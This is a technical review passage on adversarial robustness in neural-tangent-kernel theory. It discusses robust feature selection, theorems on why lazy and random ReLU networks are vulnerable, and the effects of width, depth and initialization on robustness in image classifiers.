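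If $\Delta$ is the Laplacian on the sphere, a harmonic $H_k$ of degree $k$ satisfies $-\Delta H_k = k(k+d-2)H_k$. Scale the harmonic so that its mean square is 1. Integration by parts then gives its mean squared gradient along the sphere:

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla H_k\|^2 = -\mathbb E[H_k\,\Delta H_k] = k(k+d-2).$$

For $d = 10$, this is 9 at degree 1 and 65 at degree 5. The typical gradient grows from 3 to about 8.1, so to first order an ℓ2 attack can move the output by the same amount with a perturbation 37% as large.

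By contrast, the nonzero eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel decrease in proportion to $k^{-d}$ at high degrees $k$. (Without bias terms, odd degrees above 1 have eigenvalue zero, so a harmonic of degree 5 matters only in networks with biases.) The smoothest functions therefore have among the largest eigenvalues, so training fits them first.

This calculation explains very little when applied directly to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the unit sphere in that many dimensions has 3,072 independent linear harmonics and about 4.7 million quadratic ones. If images were uniform on the sphere, the top 100 features would all be constant or linear. The linear ones would have the same average gradient, and a quadratic harmonic's typical gradient would be only 1.4 times as large. Degree alone therefore could not produce the range of robustness in Tsilivis and Kempe's plots.

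The fact that images are far from uniform probably matters more. For the linear kernel $K(x,x') = x^\top x'$ on centred data, the eigenfunctions are projections onto the principal components $u_i$, the directions along which the inputs vary most. If the variance along $u_i$ is $\tau_i$, the eigenfunction scaled to mean square 1 is $u_i^\top x/\sqrt{\tau_i}$, whose gradient has length $1/\sqrt{\tau_i}$. A direction with 100 times the variance therefore gives a gradient 10 times smaller. Images vary most in broad properties such as overall brightness and colour, and a small attack changes these little compared with the natural differences between images. This is consistent with a colour feature near the top of the spectrum. The linear case is only a guide to the experiments, which used ℓ∞ attacks and nonlinear kernels.

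When the training data are unevenly distributed, an eigenfunction also no longer has a single frequency. It can oscillate faster where training points are dense than where they are sparse, so the same feature may be robust at one image and fragile at another.

### Keeping only the robust features

An obvious defence is to discard any features that are not robust. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by their robust accuracy on validation images and summed the top $r$ to form a reduced predictor. They attacked this predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD at the usual budgets, using gradients from the reduced predictor and, separately, from the full one.

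On the car-or-plane task, keeping the most robust features gave some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate value of $r$. On the ten MNIST digits, they could not find a value of $r$ that gave both nontrivial accuracy and robustness. They concluded that robust classification probably requires data augmentation such as adversarial training, which in ordinary networks changes the kernel's eigenvectors themselves.

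One reason for the failure is that robust features can add up to a fragile predictor. In a two-class problem, the sum is safe on any input where every feature keeps the correct sign under attack, but it may fail where features disagree. Suppose one feature outputs 3 for an image of class +1, another outputs −2, and an attack can lower each by 0.8. The first feature still has the correct sign, at 2.2, but the total falls from 1 to −0.6.

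Cagnetta and colleagues describe a toy dataset in which this happens on a large scale. One coordinate equals the label $y$ with probability 0.9. Each of $d$ further coordinates is Gaussian with mean $10y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$, each of these further coordinates has mean $0.1y$ and predicts the label with 54% accuracy. The sign of their average almost always matches $y$, because the average has a mean ten standard deviations from zero.

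If an ℓ∞ attacker changes every coordinate by 0.2, the weak coordinates' means shift to $-0.1y$. Each weak coordinate is still correct 46% of the time, so it would count as robust under Tsilivis and Kempe's lenient standard, but the average of all 10,000 is now wrong almost every time. The strong coordinate keeps its 90% accuracy, but a classifier that relied on it alone would lose most of the accuracy above 90% that the weak coordinates provide on clean data.

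With ten classes, the features' predictions must disagree. $Y$ has one column per digit, and the output of $f^{(i)}$ is the number $\lambda_i^{-1}\Theta(x,X)v_i$ multiplied by a fixed list of ten numbers, $v_i^\top Y$. The predicted digit is the position of the largest output, which corresponds to the largest entry of the fixed list if the multiplier is positive and the smallest if it is negative. A single NTK feature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, so its accuracy on balanced data is at most 20%. Any accurate classifier has to combine features that are individually wrong on most images. This would account for the worse result on MNIST, which is otherwise the easier dataset, but Tsilivis and Kempe did not test this explanation.

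Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their definitions, under which a useful but non-robust feature could just be a useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one. They argue that their relabelling experiments rule this out in practice, because a network trained on such features would not have generalized to ordinary images.

### A bound on how far each feature can move

Singh and colleagues offer a proof that the top NTK features are robust. For a small change δ, they show that

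$$\big|f^{(i)}(x+\delta) - f^{(i)}(x)\big| \le \frac{C}{\lambda_i},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the change. The argument expands the feature to first order in δ and takes out the factor $\lambda_i^{-1}$ from its definition. This treats everything else as constant, but $\Theta(x,X)v_i$ also tends to shrink with the eigenvalue. At a training point it equals $\lambda_i$ times an entry of $v_i$, which cancels the $\lambda_i^{-1}$ exactly. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality takes this into account and gives a tighter bound for small eigenvalues. With $x' = x+\delta$,

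$$\big|f^{(i)}(x') - f^{(i)}(x)\big| \le \frac{|v_i^\top Y|}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\,\sqrt{\Theta(x',x') - 2\Theta(x,x') + \Theta(x,x)}.$$

For a linear kernel, an ℓ2 attack along the feature's own gradient reaches this bound. The correct rate in that case is therefore $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$.

Both bounds support the claim that features with large eigenvalues are hard to move, but they don't prove that features with small eigenvalues are fragile, since a feature may never move as far as an upper bound allows. Singh and colleagues also assume that the kernel's gradient changes smoothly with the input. For ReLU networks this assumption fails near the training points, because the angle φ in the kernel formula has a kink at zero. They checked the result numerically with a one-layer linear network on synthetic Gaussian data, and features with larger eigenvalues did move less. That network has a linear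 kernel, so the check provides little evidence about the nonlinear kernels of deeper networks.

### Robust Feature Inference

The defence that Singh and colleagues built, Robust Feature Inference, discards features from ordinary trained networks. It uses eigenvectors of the network's last hidden layer instead of those of the NTK. Write $g(x)$ for the activations of that layer and $\beta_c$ for the output weights of class $c$, so that the network's score for the class is $\beta_c^\top g(x)$. The defence then works as follows:

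1. Compute the matrix $\frac1n\sum_j g(x_j)g(x_j)^\top$ from the training images, and find its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$.
2. Give each eigenvector a score for each class, $\mu_i(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$.
3. Keep the $K$ eigenvectors with the highest scores for each class, and pool them across classes.
4. Project the output weights onto the span of the pooled eigenvectors.

This happens once, after training, and the modified network is as fast as the original. In the main experiments, $K$ equals the number of classes.

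The score comes from a lower bound on each feature's correlation with the label under attack. The bound is the feature's usefulness minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty is the same for every projection, so maximizing the bound is the same as maximizing usefulness. Singh and colleagues conclude that the most robust features are also the most informative. But a robust direction and an equally useful fragile one would get the same score.

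They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network ResNet-18, attacking the modified network with 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Interpolated adversarial training and TRADES, in the table below, are variants of adversarial training.

| Original training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% |
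| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% → 83.2% | 42.2% → 43.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 91.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 47.0% |
| TRADES | 81.2% → 80.7% | 51.9% → 53.5% |

The defence lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by almost seven points and still leaves more than 95% of images vulnerable to attack. As with the NTK features, selecting among the features of a normally trained model does not make it robust. The adversarially trained networks gain one or two points of robust accuracy and lose little clean accuracy.

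Even these small gains are uncertain, because PGD seems to have missed many successful attacks on the unmodified networks. Singh and colleagues made adversarial images for the defended version of the PGD-trained network and tested the original network on them. Its accuracy fell to 34.8%, compared with 42.2% when attacked directly. For a network trained with the C&W loss, the corresponding figures were 3.9% and 40.0%. An attack with full access to a network should be at least as strong as one transferred from another network, so the "before" figures overstate robustness.

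AutoAttack, a suite of four stronger attacks, gives a better comparison. On a larger network that already had strong adversarial training, the defence raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.5% to 60.7%. However, Singh and colleagues report 60.2% with the defence under FAB, one of the four attacks. Accuracy under the suite cannot exceed accuracy under any of its attacks, so if the settings matched, the true gain was at most 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 31.3%.

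The choice of layer also matters. When Singh and colleagues applied the same projection one layer earlier in the PGD-trained ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 36.1%.

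## Is every network in the kernel regime vulnerable?

Selecting the robust features of a trained kernel predictor did little to make it robust. This may be because no network can be robust while its weights stay close to their random starting values. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022), Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with high-dimensional inputs. But their proof depends on the initial function and on a strict limit on how far the weights move. Other researchers have proved that robust networks exist near initialization if the weights can move further.

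### Untrained networks

Wang and colleagues built on earlier results about networks with random weights. The simplest case is the linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ with standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1. The output is a random number of order 1, while the gradient, $w$, has length about $\sqrt d$, so a change of order $1/\sqrt d$ against the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign. For an MNIST image, with $d = 784$, $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.036, or about 4% of the image's length.

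A ReLU network without bias terms is linear in its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. It also satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$ at any depth, both before and after training. If β is the angle between the input and the gradient, then

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\beta|.$$

To first order, the left side is the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. A robust network of this kind must therefore have a gradient largely along the line of the input. With random weights, the gradient points in an almost random direction, and the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt d$.

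The difficult part is showing that too few neurons switch within this distance to invalidate the argument. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most random weights, following the gradient over a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ (ignoring logarithmic factors) flips the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough for two-layer ReLU networks with widths between about $d\log^2 d$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. It also notes that the same direction would work for different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight.

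Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed depth. But they also found that random networks whose depth grows as a power of $d$ can compute an almost constant function, in which case perturbing the input does not change the output's sign. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, so the result also covers infinitely wide untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ changes the classification made by random convolutional networks of fixed depth. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

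An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so flipping one doesn't really cause a mistake. Training could also turn the gradient towards the input. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers, which had learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ was 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original, or roughly a tenth of the image's norm.

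### A theorem about lazy networks

Wang and colleagues study the two-layer ReLU network from the first section, $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j b_j\,\sigma(a_j^\top x)$. The inputs have length 1, the hidden weights $a_j$ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and the output weights $b_j$ are fixed at random values of ±1. They call a network lazy if every hidden weight vector ends within $C/\sqrt m$ of where it started, for some constant $C$.

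Their theorem applies when the width lies between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For any fixed input $x$ and failure probability $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random start, moving $x$ by a single gradient step of order $1/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of every lazy network's output. The step differs between networks, but the same random start makes all of them vulnerable at $x$, so the training data and algorithm do not matter. Even adversarial training cannot help if it leaves the weights within the limit. Multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive number does not change any predictions, so the theorem also applies to scaled versions of lazy networks.

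The proof combines three bounds:

1. **The output stays of order 1.** Training changes each neuron's output by at most $C/\sqrt m$. Adding up $m$ neurons and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives a total change of at most $C$. With high probability, $|f(x)| \le 2\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)} + C$.
2. **The gradient stays of order $\sqrt d$.** It starts with a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, because about half the neurons are active. Moving the weights of active neurons changes it by at most $C$. A neuron can switch on or off only if $a_j^\top x$ started within $C/\sqrt m$ of zero, so only about $C\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons can do so. Their effect on the gradient is of order $\sqrt{Cd}/m^{1/4}$, which is small compared with $\sqrt d$ in a wide network. The final length is at least $\sqrt d/4$.
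3. **The gradient hardly changes near the input.** Within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$, it changes by only a small fraction of $\sqrt d$. This is the hardest bound to prove, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches, and the bound must hold for every direction and every lazy network at once. Both limits on the width come from this step.

Suppose $f(x)$ is positive and the attacker moves the input a distance ε against the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most $\Delta$ along the way, the new output is at most

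$$f(x) - \varepsilon\big(\|\nabla f(x)\| - \Delta\big).$$

The output starts at order 1 and the bracket is of order $\sqrt d$, so an ε of order $1/\sqrt d$ makes the output negative.

A corollary extends this from one input to a data distribution. On average over random initializations, the theorem fails for at most a share γ of the inputs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it fails for more than a tenth of them is at most $10\gamma$. With probability at least $1-10\gamma$, every lazy network therefore has a robust error of at least 0.9 against ℓ2 perturbations of size about $1/\sqrt d$. This holds for any distribution on the unit sphere, including one with the two classes at opposite poles. In that case the vulnerability comes from the network, because the data would allow a very robust classifier.

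### How far the theorem reaches

Wang and colleagues do not specify the constants in the width condition. If they are all 1, no network for MNIST can meet the condition, because the width would have to be at least 8.8 million and at most 141. The two limits first meet at an input dimension near $d = 2.97$ million, about the number of values in a one-megapixel colour photograph, where the width would have to be about $3.4\times10^{15}$.

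The upper limit is probably an artifact of the proof. Bubeck and colleagues write that a small change to their argument would raise the exponent from 0.24 to any value below 1/2. If the same change works for lazy networks, the upper limit for MNIST could rise to around a trillion, well above the lower limit. Montanari and Wu avoided an upper limit for untrained networks by showing that the function is nearly linear along its gradient, rather than in every direction. Extending their argument to lazy networks would take more work because the gradient's direction in those networks depends on the training data.

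The constants that do appear in the proof are a more serious obstacle. For $C = 1$, the bound on the change in the gradient includes a term of $327\,d^{1/4}$. That term is smaller than the guaranteed gradient of $\sqrt d/4$ only when $d$ exceeds about 3 trillion. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, and the true values may be far smaller. Still, the theorem is better evidence of how vulnerability grows with dimension than of what happens in any particular network.

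The theorem rules out robustness only if $C$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The step needed to flip the sign is roughly the output divided by the gradient. For $d = 784$, $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the first two bounds guarantee only that this ratio is at most $(4.6+10)/7 \approx 2.1$, about twice the length of the input.

Wang and colleagues proved their result only for two-layer networks and left deeper ones as an open question. Daniely and Mehalel later proved a theorem that covers deeper convolutional networks, but only before training.

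### The role of the initial function

The large gradient in the second bound comes from the initial function, and the proof shows that lazy training cannot remove much of it. The theorem therefore does not directly cover kernel regression with the initial function subtracted.

The difference can be large even when the kernel and the data are the same. In the earlier example of two training points at right angles, labelled +1 and −1, the predictor has no initial function and its decision boundary is 0.71 from each point in any dimension. A very wide network that keeps its initial function and is trained to convergence still outputs exactly +1 at the first point. But training leaves the gradient of the initial function almost unchanged in the $d-2$ directions perpendicular to both points. For $d = 784$, this part of the gradient has length about 19.8, so changing the input by about $1/19.8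 = 0.05$ flips the output's sign.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in finite networks, without assuming lazy training. Each gradient update to a hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so if those inputs all lie in a subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. If there are ℓ perpendicular dimensions and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2m)}$ with high probability, in Wang and colleagues' scaling. This is again of order $\sqrt d$ if $k/m$ and $\ell/d$ are fixed fractions.

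Real images lie fairly close to a lower-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 dimensions for MNIST, and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They also showed that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones can make a network more robust in directions perpendicular to the subspace.

But removing the initial function does not guarantee robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted it in their car-or-plane experiment, and robust accuracy still fell to zero. The random gradient that Wang and colleagues' theorem relies on cannot explain that result, so the vulnerability must come from how the kernel fits the labels.

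### The MNIST experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. They shrank the images to vary $d$ between 25 and 784, and trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons. Training stopped if any hidden weight vector moved further than $C/\sqrt m$ from its initial value, with $C$ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%.

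For each test image, they then searched for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the prediction. The length of this step relative to that of the image fell roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, while the gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt d$. Both match the theorem, even though these networks are far outside the range where its constants guarantee anything. In networks with 100,000 neurons, a larger $C$ made the required step longer, so networks whose weights could move further were harder to fool with one step.

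In a second set of experiments, they used PGD for both adversarial training and testing, with images scaled to ℓ2 norm 1. After each training update, they moved any weight vector that had left the allowed region back to its edge. With 1,000 neurons and $C = 10$, robust accuracy collapsed once the ℓ2 budget passed about $5/\sqrt d$. This threshold is 0.18 for full-size images and 1, the norm of the whole image, for images with only 25 pixels.

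They then fixed $d$ at 784 and the budget at 0.2, and varied the width and how far the weights could move. Networks whose weights could move more than about $25/\sqrt m$ became completely robust to PGD. Below that threshold, robust accuracy quickly fell to zero.

A rough calculation shows why such a threshold exists. The gradient starts with a length of about 20. If it is still about that long after training, changing the image by a vector of length 0.2 can shift the output by about 4, so the output must be at least 4 to withstand the attack. About half the neurons are active for any image, so moving every weight vector by $C/\sqrt m$ can change the output by at most about $C/2$, and $C$ must therefore be at least 8. The observed value is about three times higher, perhaps because the same weights have to work for all the images. By this argument, the necessary $C$ grows with the attack budget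 and with $\sqrt d$, but not with the width.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But $25/\sqrt m$ still has the form $C/\sqrt m$, so networks just above the threshold are also lazy by their definition, with a larger constant. Whether those networks are in the kernel regime in practice depends on their width. With 1,000 neurons, the threshold is a movement of 0.79. Since $a_j^\top x$ is standard Gaussian at initialization, up to 57% of the neurons could switch on or off for a given image, and the kernel could change a great deal. With a million neurons, only about 2% could switch. If the threshold keeps shrinking as $1/\sqrt m$, very wide networks could be robust on this task while their kernels barely change.

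### Do robust lazy networks exist?

Researchers disagree on this question. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) analysed adversarial training on the assumption that some network near initialization is robust on the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false. They add that Gao and colleagues' guarantee covers only training error, so the network could still be fragile on new inputs.

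Gao and colleagues supported the assumption by pointing out that, for many activation functions, the kernel is universal, which means it can approximate any continuous function. A robust classifier is one such function if the allowed perturbations of differently labelled points do not overlap, so a wide enough network can approximate it without moving far from initialization. For the squared ReLU activation function, they derived an explicit result that does not need the assumption.

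The two positions are compatible because they treat the constants differently. Wang and colleagues fix $C$ and consider high dimensions. Gao and colleagues fix the data and the attack, then allow as much movement and width as a robust classifier requires. In a fixed dimension, the theorem no longer applies once $C$ is large enough. How each paper treats the initial function may also matter. Wang and colleagues mention that Gao and colleagues tie the output weights together, but consider this difference possibly unimportant. If the tying makes the initial function zero, as in a network built from two identical copies with opposite signs, it removes the gradient on which Wang and colleagues' proof depends.

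Later work supports the existence of robust networks near initialization. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that ReLU networks near initialization can approximate a step function. A classifier made from such steps can stay flat around each training point and change only in the gaps between them. They used this to prove that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss with a width that grows only polynomially, provided the training points are well separated.

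Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network, stopped early enough to stay near initialization, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial test loss that any function could achieve. They multiply the network's output by a small factor $\rho$, which shrinks the initial function, so the weights must move further to compensate. The factor does not change the sign of the output, so for classification this is Wang and colleagues' network with a larger $C$. If the movement is spread evenly, each weight vector moves about $R/(\rho\sqrt m)$, where $R$ measures how complex the robust classifier is.

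The result is idealized because it assumes that training uses the strongest possible attack at every step, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently. The guarantee is also relative to the best possible function, which will itself perform badly if the attack budget is so large that the classes overlap.

Robustness could still require an impractically large network. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) constructed a data distribution that a linear classifier can separate when there is no attack. They proved that, under small ℓ∞ attacks, no function available to the NTK of a polynomial-size network does meaningfully better than guessing. This lower bound applies to every function that the kernel's features can represent, so it does not depend on the initial function. On the same distribution, a network that learns its features through adversarial training is provably robust.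 The lower bound is consistent with Li and Telgarsky's guarantee because $R$, and therefore the necessary width, can be very large.

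## How do width, depth and initialization affect robustness?

The theorems in the previous section link vulnerability to the input dimension and to how far the weights move, but they don't establish whether a wider or deeper network is more robust. Two papers used NTK theory to answer this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that width makes predictions less stable, while the other found that width eventually helps and that the effect of depth depends on the initialization. But both rely on upper bounds, and they measure robustness differently.

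### Width under adversarial training

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied networks that train on attacked images. The objective for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x \in B_\varepsilon(x)}\big[\mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y) - \mathcal L(f(x),y)\big].$$

The parameter λ sets how heavily training penalizes the increase in loss that an attack can cause. At λ = 1, the clean loss cancels, which leaves standard adversarial training. TRADES, the variant used in most of the experiments, replaces the bracketed term with a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities.

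Wu and colleagues call a prediction stable if no change within the budget alters it, even if the prediction is wrong. Their "perturbation stability" is the share of images with stable predictions. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the prediction is stable.

They trained 34-layer WideResNets, convolutional networks with an adjustable number of channels, on CIFAR-10 and estimated stability and robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives their TRADES results at λ = 6, the usual setting, and at the best λ they found for each width.

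| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, the widest network was almost nine points more accurate than the narrowest and two points less stable. At the best λ for each width, however, stability was about 72% for all three widths, and the wider networks were more robust because they were more accurate. With standard adversarial training, the best network of width 10 was less stable than the best of width 1 (65.7% against 70.3%), but its robust accuracy was higher (55.8% against 49.2%). An appendix to the 2020 preprint reports the same pattern of higher accuracy and lower stability for a wider network on ImageNet,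 a much larger image dataset.

Researchers often tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one. These results suggest that this is a mistake. Wu and colleagues propose Width Adjusted Regularization, which keeps the ratio between the two terms of the objective constant instead of λ. It records the ratio that works best in a thin network, then raises λ in the wide network whenever the penalty term is too large relative to the clean loss. At width 10, this produced λ = 16.4 and matched the robust accuracy of a full search in 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack, it reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network. Some of that gain may come from a different learning-rate schedule.

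### The bound behind the width argument

Wu and colleagues analyzed the kernel regime to explain the loss of stability. The penalty term is at most ε times the length of the largest loss gradient within the budget. They proved that this length is at most of order $\sqrt{mL}$ for an $L$-layer fully connected ReLU network with width $m \ge d$ whose weight matrices stay within $R/\sqrt m$ of their starting values. They concluded that the gradient grows as the square root of the width, and that this explains why wider networks are more vulnerable.

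But an upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient does not. In Wang and colleagues' two-layer networks, the gradient is of order $\sqrt d$ both before and after lazy training. Initializing the hidden weights with variance $2/m$ and the output weights with variance 1 keeps the output at order 1 and gives the gradient an initial length of about $\sqrt d$ at any width. At $m = 100d$, $\sqrt m$ overestimates this length by a factor of about ten.

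Wu and colleagues measured larger gradients in wider networks during adversarial training. This is better evidence than the bound, but it concerns networks that were free to learn features. Wider networks also fit the data more closely, so their outputs may be steeper simply because they have learned more. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, as Wu and colleagues point out, and stability fell as training progressed.

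### Average robustness

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measured how far a random change moves the output. For a change δ spread uniformly over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, their measure is

$$\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb E\,\big|\nabla_x f(x)^\top\delta\big|,$$

averaged over inputs, changes and random initial weights. They also call this perturbation stability, but here a larger value means a less robust network.

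In high dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the measure is only about $0.8\,\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f\|/\sqrt d$. An attack of the same size along the gradient moves the output by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f\|$, which is about 35 times as much for MNIST and 70 times for CIFAR-10. For a fixed $d$, the measure still ranks networks by their average gradient length, but its absolute size is a poor guide to the effect of attacks. For example, when the gradient has length $\sqrt d$, the measure is about $0.8\varepsilon$ at any dimension, yet an attack of length $1/\sqrt d$ can move the output by 1. This agrees with the single-step theorem in the previous section.

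Zhu and colleagues bounded this measure for $L$-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime. The table gives their bounds on $\mathcal P/\varepsilon$ for a single output, up to constant factors, under three common initializations.

| Initialization | Weight variance: first layer, hidden layers, output | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d,\ 1/m,\ 1/m$ | $\big(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{1/d}\big)\,2^{-(L-2)/2}$ |
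| He | $2/d,\ 2/m,\ 2/m$ | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{1/d}$ |
| NTK | $2/m,\ 2/m,\ 1$ | $\sqrt{L^3m}\;e^{-m/L^3} + 1$ |

The exponential term grows with width up to about $m = L^3/2$, then falls quickly to zero, leaving a constant. For the NTK initialization, this constant matches the direct calculation above, where a gradient of length $\sqrt d$ gave a score of about 0.8. The theory therefore implies that width stops affecting robustness in very wide networks.

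On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer. With He initialization, the measure first rose with width and then fell, at every depth. The bound has the same shape but probably does not explain all of the rise, because its peak for two layers would be at about four neurons, well below the width of the narrowest network they trained. Very narrow networks may also have scored well because they had learned less.

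### Depth and the scale of the output

Under He and NTK initialization, depth enters the bound only through the exponential term. With 10 layers of 16,384 neurons, the exponential is about $8\times10^{-8}$. So under this bound, depth can harm robustness only if the width $m$ is not much larger than $L^3$, where $L$ is the depth.

Under LeCun initialization, the bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ with each extra layer, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth makes these networks exponentially more robust. But the initial output shrinks at the same rate. A LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by $\sqrt2$. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this divides the output by $2^{L/2}$ and leaves its sign unchanged. Before training, the two networks therefore have the same adversarial examples.

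These networks satisfy $f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x$, so one that outputs 1 for an input of length 1 must have a gradient of length at least 1, which corresponds to a score of about $0.8/\sqrt d$. For large $L$, the LeCun bound falls below that value, so it cannot describe a deep network once training has scaled its outputs back up to fit labels of ±1. In the MNIST experiments, the measure did fall with depth under LeCun initialization and rise under He initialization. Small outputs may account for part of the fall, since Zhu and colleagues warn that deep LeCun networks are hard to train.

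The same problem affects their result outside the kernel regime. They proved that two-layer networks with very small initial weights become more robust as width grows. For weights with standard deviation $1/m^2$, the bound falls roughly as $m^{-1.5}$. (Their example gives $m^{-2.5}$ because it omits the larger of two terms.) However, the theorem covers only the early part of training. If the gradient tends to zero, so does the output, which means the network cannot yet have fitted its labels.

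In their experiments, two-layer networks with this initialization scored better than lazy ones, and wider networks scored steadily better. With 16,384 neurons, the starting weights have a standard deviation of about $4\times10^{-9}$, so the networks' initial outputs are almost zero and they may learn slowly. Showing that feature learning made them more robust would require a comparison at equal accuracy.

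The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the kernel regime, with the output held at a fixed scale, the width of a very wide network has little effect on its initial gradient. Wu and colleagues' upper bound is too loose to show this. Their experiments concern worst-case attacks on adversarially trained networks. At a fixed λ, extra width improved the accuracy of these networks by more than it reduced their stability. In both papers, a network could also have looked stable because it had learned little.

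### An exactly solvable case

Dohmatob and Bietti studied a regression problem in which one can calculate accuracy and sensitivity exactly. They used a setting from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, who had already derived the test errors. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, and the target is quadratic:

$$f_*(x) = x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}(B),$$

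where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Training data are unlimited, so noise and overfitting play no part. The width and the input dimension grow together, with $m/d$ tending to a constant ρ.

Their measure of robustness is the model's mean squared input gradient, divided by that of the target:

$$\text{relative sensitivity} = \frac{\mathbb E\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\|\nabla_x f_*(x)\|^2}.$$

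Higher values mean the model is less robust, although the paper calls the measure "robustness". A constant function scores 0 and a perfect copy of the target scores 1. Because the measure uses squares, a score of 0.5 means an attack within a small radius $r$ typically moves the model's output about 71% as far as it could move the target.

With the activation $\sigma(u) = u^2$, up to a constant, all the models compute a quadratic function $x^\top M x - \mathrm{tr}(M)$, but they differ in which matrices $M$ they can reach:

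- **The fully trained network** learns the $m$ directions in which the target is strongest, and reproduces $B$ exactly in those directions.
- **The NTK model** depends on the random subspace spanned by the starting weights. It can match all of $B$ except the part that lies entirely outside this subspace.
- **The random features model**, with starting weights spread evenly over all directions, captures only the average strength of $B$.

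Test error here means the mean squared error divided by the target's variance. For the NTK model with $\rho \le 1$, Ghorbani and colleagues' formula is

$$\text{test error} = (1-\rho)^2(1-\beta) + (1-\rho)\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B)^2}{d\,\|B\|_F^2},$$

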